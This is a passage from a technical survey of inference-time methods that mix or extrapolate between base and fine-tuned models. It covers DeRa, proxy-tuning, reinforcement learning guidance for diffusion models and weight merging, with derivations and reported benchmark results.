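Liu and colleagues provide some evidence on the size of the error in practice by comparing DeRa with models retrained at β/w on a summarisation task. One measure was how often a model assigned a higher average log-probability per token to the summary people preferred than to the one they rejected. DeRa and the retrained models scored similarly on this measure at small w, and the gap widened as w rose, although an automated judge found their summaries about equally good even at w above 1. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to the approximation, but retraining also stops short of its optimum, and the log-probability measure cannot separate the two causes.

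Sequential Monte Carlo can correct the error at extra cost. At each step, DeRa divides by the normaliser

$$z_w(s)=\sum_v \pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid s)^{1-w}\,\pi_{\text{ft}}(v\mid s)^{w}.$$

To undo this division, one generates several responses in parallel and multiplies each one's weight by the normaliser z_w at every step. Occasional resampling copies responses with high weights and drops those with low weights. In the example at w = 2, the normaliser is 1 at the first token and 1.25 after A. Half of the responses start with A, and their share of the total weight becomes 0.625/(0.625 + 0.5) = 0.56, which is the exact answer.

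*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) develops this approach for combinations of language models. The approach's accuracy depends on how many responses are run. For the related problem of sampling the power distribution, *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that existing samplers, including sequential Monte Carlo ones, are inaccurate under realistic compute budgets.

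The correction may also make little practical difference. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) multiplies one model's predictions for an answer across several chains of reasoning, and tests a similar correction. The correction mostly changed the wording, so the paper keeps the token-by-token rule, which takes less compute. However, that experiment corrected only the answers, and errors could be larger in long responses at high w. It is also unclear whether the exact mixture would produce better text at high w, because it favors responses with high implicit reward more strongly than DeRa does, which would also amplify any flaws in that reward.

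### Vocabulary and sampling settings

Step 2 adds logits entry by entry, so each position in the two lists must stand for the same token. RL fine-tuning normally doesn't change the vocabulary, so a model and its base usually meet this condition. If developers added tokens after training the base model, such as chat-turn markers, the base model has no meaningful logits for them. For models with different tokenizers, *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* mixes predictions for the next byte instead. It gets these by using a search to approximate the total probability of all token sequences that spell the same string.

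Temperature divides the logits by a number T before the softmax. Dividing both models' logits by the same T before mixing gives the same result as dividing the mixed logits. Either way, the exponents on the two models add up to 1/T instead of 1, and the mixture no longer corresponds to a KL coefficient of β/w. The fake-credit-card responses from Zephyr-7b used T = 0.7, which makes the exponents add up to 1.43. Greedy decoding, the limit as T goes to zero, always takes the token with the highest mixed logit, so changing w affects the output only when it changes which token that is.

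The order does matter for top-k and top-p sampling. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both effectively set the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity. If this happens before mixing, then at w = 2 a token that only the base model excludes gets a mixed logit of plus infinity, because the base model's weight is negative. If both models exclude the token, the result is undefined. Truncation therefore has to come after mixing. Even then it offers limited protection at high w, because mixing may already have lifted an unlikely token into the set that truncation keeps.

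Numerical precision also matters more under extrapolation (w > 1). If each model's logits are off by up to ε, the mixed logits can be off by up to (2w − 1)ε, which is 3ε at w = 2 and 19ε at w = 10. Liu and colleagues loaded both Zephyr models with 4-bit weights to save memory, which is reasonable near w = 1 but could contribute to incoherent text at high w.

### Running costs

Liu and colleagues estimate that DeRa doubles decoding time and memory. Every token needs a pass through each model, and each model has its own key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Running the models in parallel on separate hardware reduces decoding time but not total computation.

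Mixing takes less memory if RL trained only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra parameters on top of a frozen base model. One copy of the base weights can then serve both models, with the adapter on for one pass and off for the other. Mixing still requires both passes and two caches.

Distillation removes the extra computation at inference, but the weight can no longer be adjusted. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) train the base model to match the mixed next-token distribution at one chosen w. Their base model was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and their fine-tuned model was DeepScaleR, which had taken 3,800 GPU-hours of RL. Distillation took 200 steps with 16 examples each. At w = 1.5, the new model solved 41% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, compared with 37.5% for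 DeepScaleR, and used about 5% fewer tokens. The accuracy gain is weak evidence of improvement on its own, because the test has only 30 problems and accuracy on two other benchmarks was almost unchanged.

### Single-model versions with an added layer

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, fit both models into one network and keep w adjustable. They copy the transformer's first layer and insert the copy in front of the original. Each layer adds its output to its input, so setting the copy's final projections to zero makes it add nothing, and the network initially behaves exactly as before. They then train only the added layer with DPO.

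At inference, the model processes the text both with and without the added layer. Both paths go through the original layers, and step 2 of DeRa combines the resulting logits. The added layer is at the bottom because alignment training has more effect there. Tuning only the bottom layer of Llama 3.1 8B gave a win rate of 24.8% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, compared with 8.2% for tuning only the top layer.

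Zhu, Xie and colleagues call this design InRa, for inference-time realignment, and report the same dialogue results for it, so their paper isn't an independent replication of the earlier one. It adds a comparison with DeRa, which mixes the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model with a fully DPO-trained one. The table gives Arena-Hard win rates in percent, judged by another language model.

| Model | SFT | Full DPO | InRa, w = 1 | InRa, w = 2 | DeRa, w = 2 |
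|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.0 | 11.6 | 11.0 | 21.8 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6 | 26.2 | 24.4 | 34.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.8 | 15.6 | 14.8 | 15.3 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 50.3 | 58.0 |

At w = 1, the single added layer comes within two points of full DPO on all four models. At w = 2, DeRa does better on the two larger models and worse on the two smaller ones. The comparison on the smaller models is less certain because DeRa's two scores for Llama 3.2 3B on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, match its scores for Qwen2.5 1.5B to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

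The added layer works poorly in multi-turn conversation. On the second turn of MT-Bench, a test of two-turn dialogues scored out of 10, InRa with Qwen2.5 7B fell from 7.01 at w = 0 to 6.70 at w = 1 and 5.58 at w = 2. In one dialogue, the first turn was a puzzle about parked cars and the second asked for their colours in reverse order, but the model listed popular car colours instead. Both papers attribute this weakness to the preference data, which contained only single-turn dialogues. But full DPO on the same data scored 7.80 and DeRa at w = 2 scored 8.28, so the data cannot be the whole explanation, and training only one layer probably contributes. Keeping w = 2 on the first turn but lowering it to 0.3 on the second raised the score to 7.71.

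InRa's largest savings are in training. For Qwen2.5 7B, it updated 222 million parameters instead of 7.3 billion and took 50 minutes instead of 3 hours and 35 minutes. At inference it needs only one set of weights, but the two paths stay separate until the logits, so each token still requires almost as much computation as under DeRa. The key-value cache also doubles. Zhu, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that throughput falls in vLLM, a common inference engine, but don't say by how much. Merging the two paths in an early layer would avoid much of this overhead, but they found that it harmed performance and often produced strings of exclamation marks.

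They also used the added layer to control how long a model reasons before it answers. This version used supervised training on short solutions, so w = 0 was the original slow reasoner and w = 1 a fast one. With a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the effect of w was very uneven. Between w = 0.5 and w = 0.75, average response length on the 2024 AIME fell from 8,718 tokens to 712, and accuracy fell from 43% to 11%. A negative weight extrapolates away from the fast reasoner. At w = −0.25, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was about four points higher than at w = 0.

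### A small pair steering a larger model

Mixing as described so far requires a fine-tuned version of the model in question. For a large model that has none, a smaller pair can supply the difference. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, introduced this method, emulated fine-tuning, before DeRa existed. With a weight added, its mixed logits are

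$$b_v^{\text{large}}+w\left(f_v^{\text{small}}-b_v^{\text{small}}\right).$$

If the large and small base models are the same, the method is DeRa. The basic method uses w = 1. One of their examples is the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small fine-tuned model answers with the wrong city. The large base model favours correct facts but may give his year of birth instead. The difference between the small models raises the probability of cities, and the large model's logits favour the right city.

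The per-token approximation is less accurate in emulated fine-tuning than in DeRa. DeRa is exact at w = 1 because the ratio of fine-tuned to base probability averages to one over the base model's own continuations. In emulated fine-tuning, the ratio comes from the small pair of models but the continuations come from the large model, so the average is generally not one, and the approximation is inexact even at w = 1.

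Running the models, however, takes less computation. A 70-billion-parameter model combined with two 7-billion-parameter models uses 84 billion parameters per token, 20% more than the large model alone. Speculative decoding can speed up sampling by having the small fine-tuned model draft several tokens, which the full combination then checks together. Mitchell and colleagues measured a speedup of nearly 2.5 times, with no change in the distribution of samples.

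The experiments used models from the Llama and Falcon families, with GPT-4 as the judge. On average, combining a large base model with a small pair (a small base model and its fine-tuned version) achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that a large fine-tuned model has over a small one. Scaling up only the pretrained model mainly improved factual accuracy, while scaling up only the fine-tuning mainly improved helpfulness. A small pair is therefore a better substitute for large-scale fine-tuning when the goal is factual accuracy than when it is helpfulness.

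Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, used the same formula as a practical replacement for tuning a large model, and called it proxy-tuning. They used the difference between the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base and chat models to steer the larger Llama 2 base models. The chat models had both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so this difference includes more than RL. Averaged over five evaluations, proxy-tuning closed 91% of the gap between the base and chat models at 13 billion parameters and 88% at 70 billion.

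The results behind these averages vary widely. At 70 billion parameters, proxy-tuning scored 85.1% on the open-ended version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, while the directly tuned model scored 79.6%. On grade-school mathematics, proxy-tuning raised accuracy from 9.6% to 32.0%, but direct tuning reached 51.8%. In programming, a 13-billion-parameter model guided by a code-trained 7-billion-parameter model passed 65.7% of one set of problems, fewer than the guide alone (68.9%). Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that a larger general-purpose model adds little once the small one has specialised.

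Proxy-tuning needs only the large model's output probabilities, and sometimes only some of them. OpenAI exposed just the top five log-probabilities at each step for GPT-3.5, which was enough for Liu, Han and colleagues to improve its answers about recent events. The models must share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by working with bytes, and uses a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models to steer Llama 3.1 8B. The combination consistently outperformed both the Llama base model and the small tuned model.

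Later work applies the idea to models trained with RL to reason. *RAST* (2025) adds the logit difference of a small RL-trained pair to a larger base model, with an adjustable weight. In its main example, the difference raises the logits of tokens such as "instead", which can start a change of approach, and leaves those of tokens such as "of" unchanged. *ProxyThinker* (2025) does the same for models that reason about images. In one example, the small RL-trained model mostly restated the answer options when it tried to reflect, but adding the logit difference led the larger model to reflect more usefully and choose the right answer.

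*Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the difference between two models to train a third, so that only the third has to run afterwards. The third model's benchmark score rose from 18.4 to 46.6 when the pair was an RL-trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and its base. Four pairs that differed only in size produced much smaller gains, even though the larger model in each pair was more capable. The gain depended both on how large the difference between the paired models was and on whether that difference was relevant to the task.

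## Mixing denoising predictions in an image model

At each step, an image model predicts how to make a noisy image less noisy. The base and fine-tuned models' predictions can be mixed in place of next-token logits, with the same weights, 1 − w and w. Jin and colleagues call this Reinforcement Learning Guidance (RLG). As with tokens, mixing at each step only approximates the geometric mixture of finished outputs.

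### How diffusion and flow models generate

Training uses noisy copies of real images. To make one, the training code scales an image x₀ and adds Gaussian noise ε:

$$x_t=a_t\,x_0+\sigma_t\,\varepsilon .$$

The noise level t runs from 0, a clean image, to 1, pure noise. Let p_t be the distribution of noisy images x_t at level t. A diffusion model learns the score, ∇log p_t(x), which points toward more probable noisy images. A flow model learns the velocity, the rate at which x_t changes with t, averaged over the clean images that could have produced it. To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise and uses these predictions to step back to t = 0. Deterministic samplers follow the velocity, while stochastic samplers follow the score more strongly and add a little fresh noise at each step. With perfect predictions and small enough steps, both produce the right distribution.

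The score and the velocity carry the same information, because

$$v_t(x)=\frac{\dot a_t}{a_t}\,x+\sigma_t\left(\frac{\dot a_t}{a_t}\sigma_t-\dot\sigma_t\right)\nabla\log p_t(x),$$

where a dot means the rate of change with t. The first term does not depend on the model. Since the mixing weights add up to one, this term passes through the mixture unchanged, so mixing two velocities is the same as mixing two scores. Both models must use the same a_t and σ_t, which fine-tuning normally leaves alone.

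### The RLG procedure

RLG needs the base model, the fine-tuned model, a prompt and a value of w:

1. Draw an image of pure Gaussian noise.
2. Give the noisy image, its noise level and the prompt to both models, which return the velocities v_base and v_ft.
3. Compute (1 − w)v_base + w v_ft.
4. Use an ordinary solver to move the image along this velocity to the next noise level.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the noise is gone. Jin and colleagues use 20 rounds. Both models work on the same image throughout, as they work on the same response in DeRa.

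The formula in step 3 comes from an older method, reward guidance, which adds the gradient of a reward R to the base model's score:

$$\hat s(x)=s_{\text{base}}(x)+\eta\,\nabla R(x).$$

The number η sets the strength. This requires a reward with a usable gradient, and some rewards have none. Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Blend*, give the size of a JPEG file as an example. Jin and colleagues replace R with the implicit reward, defined separately at each noise level:

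$$R_t(x)=\beta\log\frac{p_{\text{ft},t}(x)}{p_{\text{base},t}(x)}.$$

The gradient of a log-probability is a score, so the gradient of R_t is β(s_ft − s_base), and both models already supply those scores. Substituting it and writing w for ηβ gives

$$\hat s(x)=s_{\text{base}}(x)+w\big(s_{\text{ft}}(x)-s_{\text{base}}(x)\big)=(1-w)\,s_{\text{base}}(x)+w\,s_{\text{ft}}(x).$$

This derivation assumes that the fine-tuned network still predicts the score of its own outputs after noise is added to them. Pretraining enforces this, but RL may not, because the reward depends only on the finished image. Two networks can produce the same finished images through different denoising steps, and mixing each with the base model would give different results.

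### Prompt guidance and running costs

Image models usually also use classifier-free guidance on the prompt, which takes two predictions per step. *DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) first applies prompt guidance within each model and then mixes the two results, so each step takes four network evaluations instead of two.

With a prompt-guidance scale γ, the mixture expands to

$$(1-w)(1-\gamma)\,v_{\text{base}}(\varnothing)+(1-w)\gamma\,v_{\text{base}}(c)+w(1-\gamma)\,v_{\text{ft}}(\varnothing)+w\gamma\,v_{\text{ft}}(c),$$

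where c is the prompt and ∅ an empty one. Jin and colleagues keep γ fixed while they vary w, at 4.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, 5.0 for Stable Diffusion XL and 7.5 for versions 1.4 and 1.5. At γ = 4.5 and w = 2, the four coefficients are 3.5, −4.5, −7 and 9. If each prediction can be off by some small amount, the mixture can be off by 24 times that amount, compared with 8 times for the fine-tuned model alone.

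Cheng and colleagues timed similar mixtures on Stable Diffusion 1.5. A single model took 5.46 seconds per image, and a mixture of two took 11.11. Guiding generation with the gradient of an explicit reward took 121.58 seconds, and a method that searches over many candidate images took 185.26.

They also avoided the extra computation when all the weights are positive by running only one model at each step, picked at random with probability equal to its weight. In the limit of small steps, the results have the same distribution as the full mixture. Generation took 5.64 seconds with this method. It cannot extrapolate, because extrapolation needs a negative weight, such as −1, which cannot be a probability.

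### Where the link to β/w holds

At every noise level, the mixed score is exactly the gradient of

$$\log\left[p_{\text{base},t}(x)^{1-w}\,p_{\text{ft},t}(x)^{w}\right].$$

At t = 0, this is the geometric mixture of finished images, which in the ideal case is the tilted distribution for a KL coefficient of β/w. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, Jin and colleagues call the choice of w "mathematically equivalent" to adjusting the KL coefficient. That is true of the formula at t = 0, but the sampler begins at t = 1. To be sure of ending at the target distribution, it should follow the score of the noised target at each noise level. Noising a geometric mixture generally gives a different distribution from mixing two noised distributions. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which RLG inherits from classifier-free guidance, in the discussion section of their 2025 preprint.

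Cheng and colleagues derive the score that the sampler should follow. For a model trained to the optimum at β, it is

$$\nabla\log p_{\text{base},t}(x)+\nabla\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\,\middle|\,x_t=x\right].$$

The average is over the finished images x₀ that the base model could produce from the noisy image x. For a model retrained at β/w, the second term would be ∇log 𝔼[e^(wr/β) | x]. RLG uses w∇log 𝔼[e^(r/β) | x] instead. DeRa differs from the exact token-by-token rule in the same way, except that the averages there are over possible continuations rather than finished images.

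The two terms agree for a single Gaussian with a linear reward. Suppose the base model draws a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance V, and the reward is c times that number. Tilting shifts the mean to μ + cV/β and leaves the variance unchanged. The target at w has mean μ + wcV/β and the same variance. Noise increases all three variances equally, so the mixed score matches the noised target's score at every noise level. RLG is therefore exact here for any w, including values above 1.

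Even with a quadratic reward, the samplers do not match the target. If the base model has mean 0 and variance 1, and e^(r/β) is e^(−x²), then the fine-tuned model has variance 1/3 and the target at w has variance 1/(1 + 2w). The table compares the target variance with the variances that the samplers produce when both models are perfect and the steps are very small.

| w | Target variance | Deterministic sampler | Stochastic sampler |
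|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

At w = 2, both samplers produce too little variety, and the deterministic sampler's outputs have barely half the variance they should. Interpolation produces too much variety, but the error is smaller.

When a distribution has several clusters, mixing can also give them the wrong probabilities. In an image version of the previous section's two-token example, AG and AH are two similar kinds of picture and B is very different. At high noise levels, where the sampler commits to A or B, noise hides the difference between AG and AH. Both models give A and B equal probability there, so the mixture does too. At w = 5, it would generate A about half of the time instead of 79%.

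Guidance with an explicit reward has another problem that RLG largely avoids. The average of e^(r/β) over possible finished images is hard to compute, so practical methods often estimate it from one or a few samples. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) shows that this estimate alone causes reward hacking, even for a Gaussian. With a single sample and the quadratic reward above, the variance falls to 0.14, compared with 0.33 under exact guidance. The estimate also fails to move samples towards a distant cluster with higher reward. A well-trained fine-tuned model has already learned the effect of the average, so neither error arises at w = 1.

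### The one-dimensional test

The small flow model on which Jin and colleagues tested the β/w identity had two clusters, so RLG should not be exact for it. The base distribution was 0.7 N(−2.5, 0.25) + 0.3 N(2.5, 0.49), the reward was 0.1x and β was 0.3. Tilting multiplies the density by e^(kx) with k = 0.1w/0.3 = w/3. If the second parameter of each Gaussian is its variance, the odds of the right-hand cluster against the left-hand one become

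$$\frac{0.3}{0.7}\,\exp\left(5k+0.12k^2\right).$$

The exponent contains 5k because the means are 5 apart, and 0.12 is half the difference between the variances. The formula puts 30% of the samples in the right-hand cluster at w = 0, 70% at w = 1, and 93% at w = 2. Treating the parameters as standard deviations instead of variances changes these figures by less than a percentage point.

A numerical solution of the mixed equation for two perfect models puts about 91% of the samples on the right at w = 2, so the mismatch lowers that share by less than two percentage points. This near-agreement is partly luck, because two errors nearly cancel. At pure noise, a model's best prediction of the finished number is its average output, which is −1.0 for the base model and 1.1 for the fine-tuned one. Extrapolating to w = 2 gives 3.2, beyond the centre of the right-hand cluster, whereas a retrained model's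 average would be 2.4. The mixture therefore pushes samples too hard to the right at first, and later pushes those still on the left too weakly.

The test compares histograms of samples with theoretical curves, where the difference between 91% and 93% is easy to miss. The test shows that training came close to the optimum and that mixing moves probability between the clusters about as far as β/w predicts. It is a poor test of the noise mismatch because the reward is linear, which makes RLG almost exact within each cluster.

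### Comparisons with retrained models

For images, no formula gives the target distribution, so the closest available check is to retrain at β/w and compare. Cheng and colleagues did this for the KL-control variant of Diffusion Blend (DB-KLA). DB-KLA uses the same weighted sum as RLG with a stochastic sampler, but they justify it differently, by replacing log 𝔼[e^(r/β) | x] with 𝔼[r/β | x], which swaps the order of the exponential and the average. The replacement is proportional to 1/β, so dividing β by w multiplies it by w, and the mixing rule follows.

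Cheng and colleagues bound the error of this replacement at each step. The error shrinks as the noise clears and the reward of the finished image becomes predictable, and it is zero if the reward equals a function of the noisy image plus independent noise. A small β makes the bound worse, and they warn that the method may fail when β/w is very low. The bound covers only the score at a single step and does not measure how far the finished images end up from the target.

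They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 at β = 0.1 on 25 prompts about coloured objects. The reward was ImageReward, a network trained on human preferences and used here to measure how well an image matches its prompt. They chose a small prompt set because the theory assumes that RL converges, and it does so reliably on this set. On 1,000 new prompts, the average reward of the mixtures closely followed that of models retrained at each KL coefficient. In some cases where the retrained model got an object's colour wrong, a mixture with w above 1 got it right. This suggests that w controls reward as intended, but two models can earn the same average reward with quite different images.

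Diffusion Blend also mixes models trained on different rewards. With equal weight on ImageReward and an aesthetic score, the mixture scored 0.27 on ImageReward and 0.21 on aesthetics. A model retrained on the combined reward scored 0.34 and 0.14, so both averaged 0.24. The retrained model scored slightly higher when the weights were uneven. With 80% of the weight on ImageReward, for instance, its combined score was 0.32, compared with 0.29 for the mixture.

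Manujith and colleagues made a larger comparison with Stable Diffusion XL. Their method, DeRaDiff, uses the stochastic sampler, in which each model outputs a Gaussian distribution for the next, slightly cleaner image. DeRaDiff samples that image from the geometric mixture of the two Gaussians. If their means are μ_base and μ_ft and they share a variance, the mixture has that variance and the mean (1 − w)μ_base + wμ_ft. Each mean is a fixed linear function of the model's prediction, so mixing the means is equivalent to taking RLG's weighted sum of the predictions.

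They aligned the model at six KL coefficients and tried to reproduce each result by mixing. The table shows PickScore scores for the mixtures built from the model trained at β = 2000. PickScore is another network trained on human preferences.

| Target β | w | Retrained model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 0.2273 | 0.2243 |
| 1000 | 2 | 0.2314 | 0.2296 |
| 5000 | 0.4 | 0.2311 | 0.2312 |
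| 8000 | 0.25 | 0.2312 | 0.2309 |
| 10000 | 0.2 | 0.2308 | 0.2305 |

Manujith and colleagues report these gaps as percentages of the score, none larger than 1.4%. This understates them, because the retrained models' scores differ by only 0.0041 from best to worst. The gap is 44% of that range at w = 2 and 73% at w = 4, while the largest interpolation gap is 7%. The three models with the largest β score so similarly that even the small interpolation errors are about as large as the differences between them. On a second preference score, HPS v2, the mixture at w = 2 scored almost the same as the retrained model, so the size of the error depends on the measure.

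They attribute the weaker results above w = 1 to the negative weight on the base model, which can make the variance of the mixed Gaussian invalid. This can happen only if the two models use different variances, but their main theorem assumes a shared variance, which makes the mixed variance the same at every w. The noise mismatch and imperfect training are therefore more likely causes. They also caution that some mixtures produce images that look different from the retrained model's, even when the scores match closely.

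Interpolation could also undo reward hacking. The model trained at β = 500 produced visibly over-optimised images, and mixing it with the base model at w = 0.25 recovered much of the detail and style of the model trained at β = 2000.

*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduces CFGRL, which interpolates scores in the same way for offline RL, where a system learns to act from a fixed record of past behaviour. If the geometric mixture is exact, expected reward never falls as w rises, which is consistent with the title's claim. Jin and colleagues regard CFGRL as concurrent work and note that it covers only offline RL and simple tasks.

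### Correcting the mismatch

One remedy is to vary w with the noise level. In the quadratic-reward example, a sampler can reach the target for w = 2 exactly if its weight starts at 1.2 in pure noise and rises to 2 as the noise is removed. A constant weight of 2 is too strong early on, which explains the lost variance. Dandapanthula and Boffi propose a similar schedule for explicit rewards to correct the error from single-sample estimates. Their guidance starts weak and reaches full strength at the end.

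The right schedule for real images is unknown. *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model* (Galashov et al., 2026) learns guidance weights by reducing the difference between images partway through guided sampling and noised samples from the true target. It also extends the approach to reward-tilted targets. Learning the weights takes some training but leaves the image model unchanged.

A second remedy is to add corrector steps. After each ordinary step, the sampler stays at the same noise level and repeats the update

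$$x\leftarrow x+\tfrac{\delta}{2}\,\hat s(x)+\sqrt{\delta}\,\xi,$$

where ŝ is the mixed score, δ is a small step size and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise. This is Langevin dynamics. With small steps and enough repetitions, it brings the samples to the distribution whose score it follows, which here is the geometric mixture of the two noisy distributions. The samples then follow these mixtures down to t = 0, where the mixture is the target, and it no longer matters that the earlier ones were not noised versions of it. Bradley and Nakkiran's *Classifier-free guidance is a predictor-corrector* (2024) connects ordinary prompt guidance to this scheme. A stochastic sampler already includes some Langevin dynamics, which is why its variance in the table above is closer to the target. Each corrector step costs as many network evaluations as an ordinary one, and many repetitions may be necessary if the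 distribution has well-separated clusters.

The third remedy, Feynman–Kac correction, is the image counterpart of sequential Monte Carlo for tokens. Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues apply it to guidance and to products of models in *Feynman-Kac correctors in diffusion* (2025). The Gaussian steps of DeRaDiff show how it works. The geometric mixture of two Gaussians with variance s² needs rescaling at every step, and the normaliser is

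$$z=\exp\left(\frac{w(w-1)\,\lVert\mu_{\text{ft}}-\mu_{\text{base}}\rVert^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

An ordinary mixed sampler leaves out this factor. As with tokens, the correction runs many images in parallel, multiplies each one's weight by z at every step and occasionally resamples. When w is 0 or 1, z is 1 and the correction has no effect. When w is above 1, it gives more weight to images on which the models disagree, and when w is between 0 and 1, to those on which they agree. With perfect models, small steps and enough images, the samples follow the target distribution exactly.

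The number of images needed can be a serious obstacle, because the exponent in z sums squared differences over every image dimension and every step, which may leave a few images with nearly all the weight. The sampler must also be stochastic, because a deterministic one would turn all the resampled copies of an image into the same picture.

*RNE* (He, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related difficulty. Many forms of control at inference need the probability densities of the noisy images, but a diffusion model provides only the denoising steps, so the paper develops an estimator for those densities.

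All three remedies assume that each model's predictions are the scores of its own noised outputs. If this is no longer true of the fine-tuned model after RL, even a perfect correction can lead to a different distribution from the one corresponding to β/w.

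## Mixing weights instead of outputs

Weight mixing applies the same arithmetic to the models' parameters instead of their predictions:

$$\theta_w=(1-w)\,\theta_{\text{base}}+w\,\theta_{\text{ft}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+w\,\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{base}}.$$

Here θ_base and θ_ft are all the parameters of the base and fine-tuned models, and Δ is the change from fine-tuning. The formula comes from supervised learning, where Wortsman and colleagues introduced it in 2022 as WiSE-FT, a way to keep a fine-tuned image model robust.

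The merged network runs at the same speed and uses the same memory as either original, but changing w requires merging again. Serving two values of w at once takes two copies of the model, each about 14 GB for 7 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers.

Low-rank adapters avoid most of this overhead. LoRA stores the change to each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, BA. Multiplying that product by w gives the exact weight mixture, as *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026), a paper on video search, points out. Scaling both A and B by w would instead scale the change by w². A server can keep the adapter separate from the base model and use a different w for each request.

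### When it matches output mixing

Take a prompt, the response so far and one candidate for the next token. Let g(w) be the logit that the merged model θ_w gives this token. Its Taylor expansion around the base model is

$$g(w)=g(0)+w\,g'(0)+\tfrac{w^2}{2}\,g''(0)+\dots$$

The slope g′(0) is the gradient of the logit multiplied by Δ. The curvature g″(0) is ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the matrix of the logit's second derivatives. Setting w = 1 gives the fine-tuned model's logit, g(1). Output mixing moves along the straight line through g(0) and g(1):

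$$(1-w)\,g(0)+w\,g(1)=g(0)+w\,g'(0)+\tfrac{w}{2}\,g''(0)+\dots$$

The two methods therefore agree to first order, and subtracting one from the other leaves

$$g(w)-\big[(1-w)\,g(0)+w\,g(1)\big]=\frac{w(w-1)}{2}\,g''(0)+\dots$$

The factor in front of the curvature is zero at w = 0 and w = 1, where both methods return one of the original models. Between them, its size peaks at 1/8 at w = 0.5. Beyond w = 1, its size grows to 1 at w = 2, 10 at w = 5 and 45 at w = 10. If the curvature is the same for every token, it cancels in the softmax.

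When weights are mixed, the logits curve as w changes because the network multiplies each layer's outputs by the weights of later layers. Suppose a logit is the product of two parameters, both 1 in the base model, and fine-tuning raises them to 1.2 and 1.5, so the logit rises from 1 to 1.8. The weight mixture gives (1 + 0.2w)(1 + 0.5w), and the output mixture gives 1 + 0.8w. At w = 0.5, the weight mixture gives 1.375 and the output mixture gives 1.4. At w = 2 they give 2.8 and 2.6, and at w = 10 they give 18 and 9.

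The second-order formula is exact for a smooth network if it uses the curvature at the right point on the line through the two models instead of at the base model. That point lies between the models for interpolation, but it can lie beyond the fine-tuned model for extrapolation. Training never reached the parameters in that region, and nothing in it keeps the curvature there small.

In weight mixing, w corresponds to a KL coefficient of β/w only to the extent that this approximation holds. Token-by-token mixing already has one error, and weight mixing adds a second. These errors change the output distribution but don't necessarily make it worse, so experiments are needed to judge the quality of merged models.

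### Logits against weights on Zephyr-7B

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on Zephyr-7B. They mixed its supervised and DPO-trained checkpoints at eleven values of w from 0 to 2, once by logits and once by parameters, and GPT-4 scored the answers to the 160 questions of MT-Bench. The researchers concluded that weight mixing is feasible but performs worse than logit mixing. The two methods are identical at w = 0 and w = 1, so the difference must come from the other values.

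A result from one pair of models and one automated judge isn't conclusive, but other findings support it. Liu and colleagues say the penalty is consistent with previous work on combining weights, and the comparison by Shi and colleagues mentioned earlier also favoured output mixing.

### Rewarded soups and linear connectivity

Averaging two networks' parameters doesn't obviously give a working network. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) tested averaging on models trained with RL. They started several RL runs from the same model, each with its own reward, and averaged the resulting parameters with positive weights that sum to one. Users can choose their preferred balance of rewards after training.

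The method depends on a hypothesis called linear mode connectivity. If θ_i are the trained parameters, λ_i the averaging weights and R_k(θ) the average score of a model on reward k, the hypothesis is that

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big)\;\geq\;\sum_i\lambda_i\,R_k(\theta_i)$$

for every reward. In words, the averaged model scores at least as well as the average of the models' scores. Rame and colleagues attribute this to the shared starting point, because pretraining keeps the fine-tuned parameters close together. Networks trained from scratch don't have the property. They also prove that the hypothesis approximately holds in a simplified case with quadratic rewards, and that weight averaging approximates output averaging when the parameters are close, in line with the expansion above.

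Their language experiments used LLaMA-7B with LoRA and PPO. For news summaries, one reward model scored completeness and another scored factual accuracy. The averaged models scored above the straight line between the two specialists, as hypothesized, and their range of trade-offs resembled that of models retrained on weighted sums of the two rewards. Averaging scored 0.367 and retraining 0.340 on the area by which each set of models fell short of an ideal point, where lower is better. For summaries of Reddit posts, averaging did slightly better, at 1.176 against 1.186. Averaging thus came close to retraining on both tasks, with only two RL runs.

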